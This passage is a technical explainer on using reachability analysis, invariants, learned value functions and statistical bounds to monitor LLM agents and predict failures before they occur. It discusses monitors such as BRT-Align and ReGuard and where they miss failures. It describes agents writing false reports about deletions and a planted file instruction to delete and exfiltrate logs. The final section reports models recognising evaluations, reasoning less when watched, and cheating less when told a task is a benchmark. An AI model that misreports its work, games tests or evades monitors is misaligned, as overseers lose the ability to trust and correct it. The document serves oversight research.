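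The backward calculation inverts the tool rule. One tool step can take the score above 0.8 only if the score is already above $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.9 = 0.667$. Repeating the calculation gives 0.519 for two steps and 0.354 for three, so an overseer who wants three tool steps of warning should set the alarm at 0.354. The risk also depends on the mode. An agent with a score of 0.7 may be one tool step from failure, but a planning step would lower its score to 0.5 or less. These figures assume that the disturbance never exceeds 0.05.

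### Sets in many dimensions

With several variables, the interval becomes a box. Boxes fit badly when the dynamics mix the variables. For example, a square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step is back where it started after eight steps. But a tool that replaces it with an upright enclosing box after each step makes the box $\sqrt{2}$ times wider each time, so the final box is 16 times too wide.

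Many tools therefore use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators, and contains the points

$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m, \qquad -1 \leq \alpha_i \leq 1.$$

A linear rule $x \mapsto Ax$ turns one zonotope into another exactly, and the tool only has to multiply the centre and each generator by $A$. A disturbance adds generators at every step, so the tool occasionally replaces the list with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger set. Alternatively, the tool can use support functions, which give only how far the set extends in chosen directions. This is enough to check a limit such as $x \leq 0.8$.

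Jumps between modes add more work. At every step the tool has to:

1. move the set according to the current flow;
2. check whether the set overlaps a guard;
3. cut out the overlapping part, enclose it in a shape the tool can store, and apply the reset;
4. continue from the new mode, and also from the old one if the system may stay there.

An agent that can be in either of two modes at each of 50 steps has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible mode sequences. A tool can keep the number of sets of states small by merging those in the same mode, but the merged set usually includes states that no run reaches, which adds false alarms.

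### Which problems an algorithm can always settle

Reachability is decidable for a class of automata if one algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every automaton in the class. In the 1990s, Alur and Dill proved that reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues extended this result to initialised rectangular automata and showed that slightly relaxing the restrictions makes the problem undecidable. Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry later proved decidability for a class with richer flows, called o-minimal hybrid systems.

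| Class | Flow within a mode | Values at a jump | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Every variable grows at rate 1 | Clocks keep their values or return to zero | Decidable |
| Initialised rectangular automata | Each variable's rate stays within a fixed interval | A variable gets a new value whenever that interval changes | Decidable |
| O-minimal automata with certain linear flows | Linear, with restrictions on the matrix | Every variable gets a new value that does not depend on the old one | Decidable |
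| Rectangular automata in general | Each variable's rate stays within a fixed interval | Variables may keep their values when the interval changes | Undecidable |

The classes of hybrid automata for which reachability is decidable either have very simple flows or discard their continuous state at jumps. An agent's activations fit neither case, because they follow complicated dynamics and most of their content carries over when the agent goes from planning to using a tool. Using discrete time does not by itself make reachability decidable, since a piecewise-linear update rule in only two variables can already simulate a general-purpose computer.

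Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide reachability for every automaton, but it may still be easy to work out for a particular one. The thermostat is outside all three decidable classes, because its temperature follows an exponential curve and keeps its value across each jump, yet we found its reachable set by hand.

A fixed horizon also makes the problem much easier. Suppose the step rules are linear, and linear inequalities define the guards, the disturbances and the failure set. Over 50 tokens there are finitely many sequences of modes, and linear programming can check exactly whether each one can lead to failure. A 50-token forecast is therefore decidable, although there may be too many sequences to check in practice.

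### What current tools can handle

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results for systems with linear flows. Two tools took part, CORA and JuliaReach. These are some of the hardest problems:

| Problem | Continuous variables | Jumps | CORA | JuliaReach |
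|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | None | 1,193 s | 3,180 s, in discrete time only |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | None | 27 s | Not solved |
| Vehicle powertrain | 51 | Between three contact zones of the gears | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Electric brake | 4 and a clock | 1,001, at nearly fixed times | 32 s | 0.17 s |
| Spacecraft that may abort its approach at any time in four hours | 4 | Between three flight modes | 239 s | Not solved |

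Neither tool solved the heat problem with a million variables. The random problems are the best guide for an ordinary user, because developers cannot tune their tools to them in advance. Progress on these has been quick. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, in which the largest random problem had 1,000 variables and took CORA 396 seconds. However, in every system the generator produces, the differences between runs shrink over time, and approximation errors shrink with them. A learned model of activations might not have this property.

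The powertrain results suggest that these tools can handle a switching linear model with 40 variables and four regimes, like the one that Carson and Reisizadeh fitted to written reasoning. But the powertrain's starting states lie on a line segment, so they vary in only one direction, while noise in a model of activations enters in all 40. The spacecraft model has only four variables, but JuliaReach failed on it when the time of the abort was too uncertain. An agent that can switch regime at any token poses a similar problem. Tool calls should be easier because the harness logs exactly when they happen, and the brake results suggest that a thousand jumps at known times are manageable.

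The limits are much lower when the flows are nonlinear. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes seven problems in the nonlinear category, with 2 to 15 variables governed by differential equations. Only CORA solved the largest, a power grid after a fault, and it took 299 seconds. On a nonlinear version of the spacecraft problem, the tool Ariadne produced too many branches to finish because it had no way to recombine them.

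A larger starting set can also make the computation harder. In a seven-variable model of enzymes, making the starting box ten times wider raised the running time of one tool, DynIbex, from 12 seconds to 1,820 seconds. JuliaReach solved both versions in about a second. For two coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to divide the starting set into 13 pieces and insert two artificial guards by hand to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably.

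A language model's own step rule is nonlinear and has far more variables than any of these problems. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) reports that four tools attempted 12 problems in a separate category for neural networks that control a physical system. That category covers components such as feedforward controllers, which are much simpler than a language model. For now, computing a reachable set for an agent requires applying these tools to a small learned model.

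### Proof with invariants

Set-based tools usually stop at a fixed horizon. A proof can cover runs of any length by using an invariant, here meaning a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. (The invariant of a mode, in the definition of a hybrid automaton, is a different thing.)

Suppose the harness in the interval example forces the agent to plan before every tool step. One planning step and one tool step together raise the score to at most

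$$0.9(0.5x + 0.15) + 0.2 = 0.45x + 0.335.$$

The invariant is that the score $x$ is at most 0.61 before each planning step. It holds at the start, where $x$ is at most 0.2. If it holds at the start of one round, the score at the start of the next is at most $0.45 \times 0.61 + 0.335 = 0.6095$, so it holds again. Between the two steps, the score is at most 0.455. The score therefore never exceeds 0.61, however long the agent runs. If the harness allowed two tool steps per planning step, the score could cross 0.8 in the third round. Calculations like this can help designers choose a harness's rules as well as check them.

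For continuous flows, a barrier certificate serves a similar purpose. This function is negative or zero on the starting states, positive on the failure states, and never increases along the flow, so no run from a starting state can reach a failure state. In the competition that Geretti and colleagues describe, the tool PRoTECT used such functions to prove the enzyme model safe for all time in 4.4 seconds, although the problem only required proving safety for 20 time units.

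A good invariant can make a hard problem much easier. In one competition problem, tools had to track the total concentration of three chemicals in a reaction. Four tools that compute sets numerically took between 25 and 6,432 seconds. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds, because the three rates of change add up to zero, so the total never changes. Its proof covers all values of the reaction constants. But KeYmaera X could not handle the power grid problem, which Geretti and colleagues expect has too many variables for its arithmetic solvers to handle easily.

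Finding the invariant traditionally takes an expert. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to find it. A hybrid game is a hybrid system in which two players make the choices, one trying to keep the system safe and the other trying to make it fail. Worst-case oversight of an agent has the same form.

In one of the five cases, a forest department has to keep a predator population and a prey population above a minimum forever. It can release more of both animals, but it doesn't know when it will next be able to do so. GPT-5 found a strategy in which the department raises both populations to the point where births and deaths balance. The populations then stay constant, so it doesn't matter how long the department waits for the next release. The invariant includes the condition that neither population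 is above its balance point, because the department can add animals but not remove them.

GPT-5 first analysed the problem and then wrote a proof script, which KeYmaera X checked. If the check failed, GPT-5 summarised what it had learned and tried again. The results were:

| Method | Cases proved |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X's existing automation | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with the full list of past attempts | 2 of 5 |
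| GPT-5 with summaries | 5 of 5 |

Each case had eight attempts and a budget of 24 dollars. For the cooling system of a nuclear plant, a set of four parallel attempts found a proof in 47 minutes for about 7 dollars, where a human expert had taken three days. In a harder task, the program also had to work out the safe strategy and the starting conditions that strategy needs, and it succeeded in four of the five cases.

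An error by GPT-5 cannot produce a false proof here, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps. Language models are therefore much safer to use for proofs than for judging directly whether an agent is safe. But the method needs explicit equations. The five cases come from well-understood physics, chemistry and ecology, and involve far fewer quantities than a four-regime model in 40 dimensions, which has 6,400 drift coefficients. Such a model may also have no simple balance point or conserved quantity to find.

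### Value functions and the limits of grids

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes a different approach. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$, a function that is positive for safe states and zero or negative for failure states. In the interval example, $\ell(x) = 0.8 - x$ would do. The value $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin that occurs in the next $k$ steps if the overseer chooses the best interventions $u$ and the disturbances $w$ are as bad as possible. It follows from a recursion:

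$$V_0(x) = \ell(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k-1}(f(x, u, w))\right\}.$$

The backward reachable tube contains the states where the value is zero or less. For an agent with a score of 0.25 that is about to take tool steps, with no intervention possible, $V_3 = 0.8 - 0.724 = 0.076$ and $V_4 = 0.8 - 0.852 = -0.052$, which agrees with the forward calculation. A positive value also measures how narrowly the agent avoids the unsafe states, and the overseer should choose the intervention $u$ that maximizes the value.

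In continuous time the recursion becomes the equation

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\left\{0,\ \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, w)\right\} = 0,$$

with $V = \ell$ at the final time. The minimum with zero ensures that looking further ahead can only lower the value, so a run that enters the failure set and leaves it again still counts as a failure.

This method copes with nonlinear flows and sets of any shape. The standard way to solve it, however, stores the value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per axis, four variables need 100 million points. Six need $10^{12}$, which fill 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Forty need

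$$100^{40} = 10^{80},$$

roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem, since even two points per axis would give about 1.1 trillion. A zonotope with 800 generators in 40 dimensions needs only about 32,000 numbers, but it represents one set with flat sides, whereas the grid holds a value for every state.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate value functions in high dimensions. This makes the calculation possible for activations, but it removes the guarantee unless someone can bound the network's error.

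### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied this approach to language models in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their method, BRT-Align, is meant to predict offensive text before the model writes it. They describe it as the first use of reachability analysis for language model safety during text generation.

The state $z_t$ is the activation vector of the last token at layer 20. The margin comes from a separate classifier that reads the text so far and estimates the probability $c$ that it is offensive. It is

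$$\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c,$$

so a state is in the failure set when the classifier considers the text at least 50 per cent likely to be offensive. Other people had trained this classifier on about 58 million tweets.

Karnik and Bansal ran each model on prompts from a dataset of harmful requests and recorded the states and margins. They then trained a small neural network to satisfy

$$V(z_t) = (1 - \gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t), V(z_{t+1})\},$$

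with $V = \ell$ at the last token and $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\gamma$ were 1, the value would be the lowest margin in the rest of the run. With 0.99 the warning fades with distance. For example, if the margin is 0.4 at every token until a final offensive one with a margin of −0.2, the value is below zero only for the last 40 tokens before it. The recursion also contains no interventions or disturbances, so it describes what the model will do if left alone. A simpler variant trains the network to predict only the margin at the end of the text.

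The monitor raises an alarm when $V(z_t) \leq 0$. The steering rule leaves the activations alone while $V(z_t)$ is above a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise it samples random changes to the vector, up to a maximum size $R$, and applies the one with the highest value.

On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5 per cent of offensive completions and passed 75.0 per cent of the others. The simpler variant flagged 96.0 per cent and passed 84.0 per cent. Two earlier control-based methods were useless as monitors on this model, since one flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing. Llama2-7b's completions were offensive for between 4 and 14 per cent of prompts, depending on the dataset. If the monitor's rates were the same on each dataset, between 14 and 39 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

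Karnik and Bansal tested five models. The steering results below cover only prompts to which the unsteered model gave an offensive reply.

| Model | Average position of the first correct alarm, in tokens | Replies no longer offensive after steering | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 85% | 33% |
| Llama2-7b | 10.2 | 73% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 69% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 54% | 30% |
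| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67% | 40% |

They report that the monitor anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. However, the figures they give are the alarm positions in the table, which are measured from the start of the reply. An alarm at token 10 gives 30 tokens of warning if the insult comes at token 40 and none if it comes at token 10. In some of their examples, the alarm comes well before the offensive words, but the average lead time is unclear.

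The same classifier defined harm, supplied the training labels and graded the steered replies, so steering may partly have produced harmful text that the classifier misses. Some replies also stopped making sense, such as a harmless one in which Llama2-7b asks how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". The permitted changes were also large. For Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the chosen $R$ was bigger than the largest activation vector the researchers had measured at that layer.

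Several things separate BRT-Align from a guarantee:

- **Greedy decoding.** Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most probable token, so each state has one future. Agents often sample their tokens. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so a strict worst-case analysis would put almost every state in the tube. As with soft guards, the modeller would need a cutoff or a probability of failure.
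- **A state without history.** The last token's vector can be nearly the same for two histories with different futures, and one value cannot be right for both.
- **No error bound.** A true value of zero or less would mean that failure is inevitable. The network only estimates this value, and no theorem limits how wrong it can be on new text. Its false alarms and misses on Llama2-7b show that the errors are substantial.
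- **The definition of harm.** Even a perfect value function would predict only the verdict of an offensive-language classifier. A polite false report about a deleted file would pass.

BRT-Align also has no discrete modes, guards or resets. It learns one value function for all of a model's text, and Karnik and Bansal did not test it on agents that use tools. For a hybrid automaton, a modeller would need a value function for each mode, linked so that the value before a jump accounts for the value after it.

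### Guardrails that learn from consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply the same kind of value function to agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They define failure by what happens in the world instead of by the text. In a shopping task, the margin is the user's budget minus the cart total. In a driving task, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

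Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that they fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates a value $Q(z, a)$ for each action $a$ that the agent might take in the latent state $z$. Training aims to satisfy

$$Q(z, a) = (1 - \gamma)\,\ell(s^+) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s^+),\ \max_{a'} Q(z^+, a')\right\},$$

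where $s^+$ and $z^+$ are the true state of the world and the latent state after the action. The maximum over the next action $a'$ makes this different from BRT-Align's value. It asks whether any later actions can still prevent failure, so a negative value marks the states from which failure is unavoidable. ReGuard lets the agent act while the value is positive and otherwise replaces the action with the one it rates safest. The definition of the latent state also allows it to include earlier observations and actions.

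The shopping task shows why a guardrail may need to look more than one step ahead. A cart contains seven items that cost 469.89 dollars. The agent may remove five of them and must end with at most 50 dollars' worth. Llama-3.1-8B, acting alone, removed items costing 68.50, 23.95 and 14.47 dollars. It still had two removals left but could no longer meet the limit, because removing the two most expensive remaining items would leave 50.99 dollars' worth in the cart. A guardrail that looked only one step ahead would not have blocked the third removal. The final cart cost 118.98 dollars for Llama-3.1-8B and 40.94 dollars for ReGuard.

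ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o. Untrained Llama models succeeded on four or five. Eight carts provide only weak evidence of a difference.

The driving results are more informative. Here each model steered a simulated car past obstacles using text descriptions:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
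| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The model fine-tuned on single actions did much better, at 81.9 per cent, when its ratings came from the policy that sees the true state. The quality of the safety signal therefore seems to matter more than whether training uses one step or many. Such perfect ratings are rarely available in practice, whereas a simulator can report whether the car crashed.

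ReGuard's monitor almost never flagged a safe action as unsafe, but it flagged only 56 per cent of the proposed actions after which its own recovery policy would fail to keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed cases to the monitor overestimating its ability to recover. For an overseer, this is the dangerous kind of error, because the monitor indicates that there is still time to intervene when there isn't.

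In a third task, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the human driver. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it classified as dangerous, the share of safe trips rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who responded only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction in these tests, so the results show that it learned to persuade the driver but don't show whether it could work out what to advise.

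Like BRT-Align, ReGuard has no bound on the error of its value function and no explicit modes. It also needs a simulator that reliably reports outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. Such a simulator would be fairly easy to build for some of an agent's false reports. For example, a test environment can check whether a file still exists and compare the result with the agent's final message. But the margin would then be either true or false, and known only at the end of the run, whereas the distance to an obstacle gives the learner information at every step.

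## Testing whether the abstraction is sound

The interval calculation proved that the first three tool steps cannot take the agent's risk score above 0.8, but it used invented rules and a disturbance that never exceeds 0.05. The proof applies to a real agent only if the model is sound, meaning that everything the agent can do is also possible in the model.

### Simulation and bisimulation

Computer scientists make this precise with a simulation relation. Write $z \to z'$ if the real system can go from state $z$ to state $z'$ in one step, and $s \to s'$ for a step of the abstraction. Write $z \sim s$ if the abstract state $s$ stands for the real state $z$. This correspondence is a simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

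1. For every state $z$ in which the real system may start, the abstraction may start in some $s$ with $z \sim s$.
2. If $z \sim s$ and $z \to z'$, then the abstraction has a step $s \to s'$ with $z' \sim s'$.
3. If $z \sim s$ and $z$ is a failure state, then $s$ is also a failure state.

To see why safety carries over, suppose the real system has a run $z_0 \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_n$ that ends in failure. Condition 1 gives a starting state $s_0$ that stands for $z_0$. Applying condition 2 once per step gives a run $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n$ of the abstraction, with $z_n \sim s_n$. By condition 3, $s_n$ is a failure state. So if the abstraction cannot fail within $n$ steps, the real system can't either.

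The abstraction may still have runs that the real system lacks. Suppose it has a single state for "the deletion has returned a result", from which the agent may write a true or a false report. In the earlier example, the agent never wrote a false report after a successful deletion, so the abstraction would raise a false alarm in that case. A bisimulation rules this out by also requiring the reverse of condition 2, so that every step from an abstract state matches a real step from each real state it stands for. In the example, splitting the state by the deletion's status meets this requirement. If the starting and failure states also match in both directions, the abstraction can fail exactly when the real system can.

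Exact matches are unrealistic for continuous variables. An approximate bisimulation requires only that each system can follow the other's steps while their values for some chosen quantity, such as the risk score, stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. To prove that the real score stays at or below 0.8, the analyst has to show that the abstract score stays at or below $0.8 - \varepsilon$. The highest score after three tool steps was 0.724, which is low enough for a tolerance of 0.05 but not for 0.1.

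Nobody can prove condition 2 for most of an agent's behaviour, because a language model can produce almost any text. The main exceptions are jumps that the harness makes impossible by checking every tool call before it runs, as in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026).

An abstraction with probabilities can also be sound if it uses ranges that contain the true probabilities. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) divides a continuous state space into cells, bounds the transition probabilities over each cell, and counts leaving the grid as a violation. The true probabilities always lie within these bounds, so a worst-case guarantee for the cells also holds for the continuous system. Setting such bounds requires knowing how the system behaves everywhere in a cell, which is possible for a robot with known equations but not yet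 for a language model's activations.

Condition 3 can fail if someone writes the specification badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A proof about a mistranslated failure set can be valid without covering the failures people wanted to prevent.

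### Why accurate prediction is not enough

One missing transition is enough to make an abstraction unsound, and average error, the usual measure of learned dynamics, may not reveal it. Suppose 100,000 recorded steps include 10 jumps into misreporting, but the model omits this transition. Even if each jump causes a prediction error of five standard deviations, the 10 errors lower $R^2$ by only $10 \times 25 / 100{,}000 = 0.0025$. The model could therefore have an excellent score even though someone could use it to "prove" that misreporting is impossible.

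Baheri and Wei show how this can happen with tool calls. They built filters for a simulated file system from 4,000 logged runs of a competent agent that never caused harm. One filter treated the observed transition frequencies as exact, so it gave hazards absent from the logs a probability of zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. When they replaced the agent with an adversarial controller, the controller caused harm every time.

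Their own filter instead assumes the worst about any action that the logs don't cover sufficiently. It forbade 4.2 per cent of possible combinations of state and action, and the adversary never caused harm. The competent agent succeeded in 99 per cent of runs with either filter, so a test with that agent alone would not have shown a difference between the filters.

### How errors grow

Even a small error at each step can ruin a long forecast. Let $F$ be the real step rule and $f$ the model's. Suppose that one step of the model is never wrong by more than $e$, and that the model's rule increases the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. If the real state is $x$ and the model's state is $y$, then after one more step

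$$\lVert F(x) - f(y) \rVert \leq \lVert F(x) - f(x) \rVert + \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \leq e + L \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

If both start from the same state, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two, and after $n$ steps

$$e(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

When $L = 1$, the sum is simply $ne$. With $e = 0.05$, these are the bounds for three values of $L$:

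| Expansion factor $L$ | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 58 |

In the last row, the possible error after 20 steps is more than three times the failure limit of 0.8, so the forecast can't rule out anything useful. Keeping the 20-step error below 0.1 would require a one-step error below 0.002. Real errors may partly cancel out, but a safety proof can't rely on this. Dantas and colleagues found that guarantees from monitoring agents as they run cover only single steps or short horizons.

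The derivation requires the largest possible one-step error, which an average such as $R^2$ doesn't provide. It also assumes that the real system and the model stay in the same mode. Near a guard, a small error can become large if only one of them switches modes. When the state is within the error bound of a guard, the analysis should cover both switching and staying in the current mode.

In the interval example, the disturbance $w$ represents the one-step error. Suppose new runs show that $w$ can be as large as 0.1 in either direction. The highest possible scores become:

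| After | With $w$ up to 0.05 | With $w$ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning step | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Tool step 1 | 0.425 | 0.52 |
| Tool step 2 | 0.583 | 0.718 |
| Tool step 3 | 0.724 | 0.896 |

The score can now cross 0.8 at the third tool step instead of the fourth. An overseer who wants three tool steps of warning has to lower the alarm threshold from 0.354 to 0.168. Since the score after the first planning step can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, the alarm may sound before the agent has used any tools.

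The invariant proof still holds if the harness forces a planning step before every tool step. A round that starts at score $x$ then ends at no more than $0.45x + 0.43$, so a score that starts at or below 0.782 stays at or below that value. The agent is still safe however long it runs, because each round shrinks earlier errors by more than half. But the margin has fallen from 0.19 to 0.018, and the proof fails if $w$ can exceed about 0.105.

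### Bounds from sampled runs

Nobody can prove a bound on $w$ for a real agent, so the usual substitute is a statistical guarantee. The simplest one uses runs without failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1 - p)^N$. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.003$, this is about 5 per cent. So after 1,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most about 0.3 per cent, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million runs. Bounding the rate at one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs without a failure.

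The bound applies only to the conditions sampled. Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers behind their filter, six language models and one scripted agent, with 150 runs each and no unsafe outcomes. This bounds each controller's rate of unsafe outcomes at 2 per cent. Pooling all 1,050 runs bounds the average rate at 0.29 per cent, although one controller's rate could be higher. Only 39 of each controller's 150 runs included an attack, in which a file contained an instruction to delete production logs and send them out. Those runs alone give a bound of 7.4 per cent, and only for that attack.

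The runs must also be independent. If 1,000 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent fails, they contain only 10 independent results, so the bound is 26 per cent.

**Conformal prediction** can provide an error bound for the reachability calculation. Suppose a modeller has fitted the dynamics and sets aside 199 further runs. They record each run's largest one-step error and sort the 199 values. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so its largest error is no greater than the 190th value with at least 95 per cent probability. If that value is 0.1, the intervals computed with $w$ up to 0.1 contain the new run's scores with at least that probability.

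Ranking whole runs is important because an error bound that holds at 95 per cent of individual steps would hold throughout a 50-step run only 8 per cent of the time if the errors were independent.

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new runs could have occurred in any order with equal probability. An overseer who starts intervening based on the model may break this assumption, because the new runs then unfold differently. The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 1 per cent of runs are deceptive, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold in 95 per cent of runs overall. To make a claim about deceptive runs, the modeller needs a separate set of them.

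**PAC bounds**, short for "probably approximately correct", state that with a chosen confidence the probability of failure is below some limit. Baheri and Wei's certificate is an example. For each combination of state and action, they estimate the probabilities of the possible next states from $n_0$ logged results. They then allow for every distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

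$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0} \ln \frac{(2^k - 2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of combinations and $1 - \delta$ is the confidence. The certificate is the highest failure probability that any permitted sequence of actions could produce with these distributions.

With 1,000 results, two possible next states, 100 combinations and 95 per cent confidence, $\beta$ is 0.13. The calculation can shift half of this, about 6.4 percentage points, to the worse outcome. So even if harm never occurred in the 1,000 results, the certificate allows a 6.4 per cent chance of it at that step. The certificate is this conservative because it must hold for all 100 combinations at once and uses an inequality that isn't tailored to rare events.

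Baheri and Wei tested their method on a small grid where they could compute the true answer. Using 12,000 logged runs, they certified a worst-case risk of 7.2 per cent, while the true figure was 0.9 per cent. With 120,000 runs, the certified figure for the same filter fell to 2.3 per cent. They also tested 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified figure.

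The certificate assumes that the list of possible next states is complete, that the environment responds in the same way whichever controller acts, and that the chosen predicates have the Markov property. The last assumption can be partly tested with the logs. Baheri and Wei checked whether the next state still depended on the previous one, given the current state and action. They found no sign of this dependence in the 15 combinations they could test in the file system. When they removed the predicate that records whether the agent has confirmation, 4 of 7 testable combinations failed the test.

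Passing this test is weak evidence that the abstraction is sound, because the test could miss a dependence on history far larger than the risk budget allows. If hidden history can change the next-state distribution by a total of $\eta$, the risk bound over $T$ steps rises by up to $T\eta/2$. Over the file system's 10 tool calls, keeping this increase within the 5 per cent risk budget requires $\eta$ to be at most 0.01. But when the researchers shuffled the histories to see what chance alone would produce, the largest measured difference reached about 0.20.

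### Refining the abstraction

When a sound abstraction raises too many false alarms, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, can make it more precise. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) traces the method to work by Clarke and colleagues in 2000. It works as follows:

1. Start with a coarse abstraction and compute whether it can reach failure. If it cannot, the real system is safe.
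2. If it can, take a path to failure, called a counterexample, and check whether the real system can follow it.
3. If the real system can, the problem is real and someone has to fix the system.
4. Otherwise the path is spurious. Split the states that made it possible and return to step 1.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a paper on investigating the decisions of autonomous systems, explains that spurious paths arise because a coarse abstraction treats different states as equivalent. In the deletion example, the coarse model contains a path from a successful deletion to a false report. The real agent never took this path in 50 recorded runs, so the modeller splits the state by adding the predicate "the last deletion succeeded". The path from a failed deletion to a false report remains, and no refinement should remove it, because the real agent took it in 20 of 50 runs.

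For software with exact rules, an algorithm can find the new predicate. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) computes it from the spurious path, and adding one such predicate was enough to prove the paper's running example safe. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) covers finite systems, where refinement must end because a finite set of states can be split only so many times. For an agent's full state, the number of splits has no practical limit. Probabilities make refinement harder still, because a counterexample may need many paths whose combined probability exceeds the risk limit, and the 2008 paper proves that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete.

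TriCEGAR applies this approach to agent traces. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* groups it with ProbGuard among methods that learn a Markov chain or Markov decision process from recorded runs. The paper lists refinement diagnostics as the way these methods check their models.

Recorded runs cannot settle step 2, however, because they can confirm that a path is real, but a path that never occurred may only be rare. After 50 clean runs, the rate of false reports following a successful deletion could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. Splitting a state does no harm if both halves keep all the original arrows. Deleting an arrow from one half can make the abstraction unsound, so the modeller should do it only if the harness prevents the jump. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the arrow and put a small upper bound on its probability.

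Replaying the agent from just before the doubtful jump may reveal missing behaviour, but the final certificate should come from separate runs. Baheri and Wei point out that their guarantee doesn't cover predicates chosen after looking at the same logs.

### When a model behaves differently under test

All of these statistical guarantees assume that test runs resemble later ones. A language model can break this assumption by recognising a test. In one test behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably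 less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

If the model suspected a test in the same proportion of 1,000 clean test runs, only 40 runs would be free of that suspicion. Those 40 runs alone would bound the failure rate at 7.2 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the full 1,000. The larger figure could be too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. But the 40 runs could also differ from real use in other ways.

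There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. An overseer who measured Fable 5.2 only with that line would underestimate its cheating without it by a factor of almost five. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

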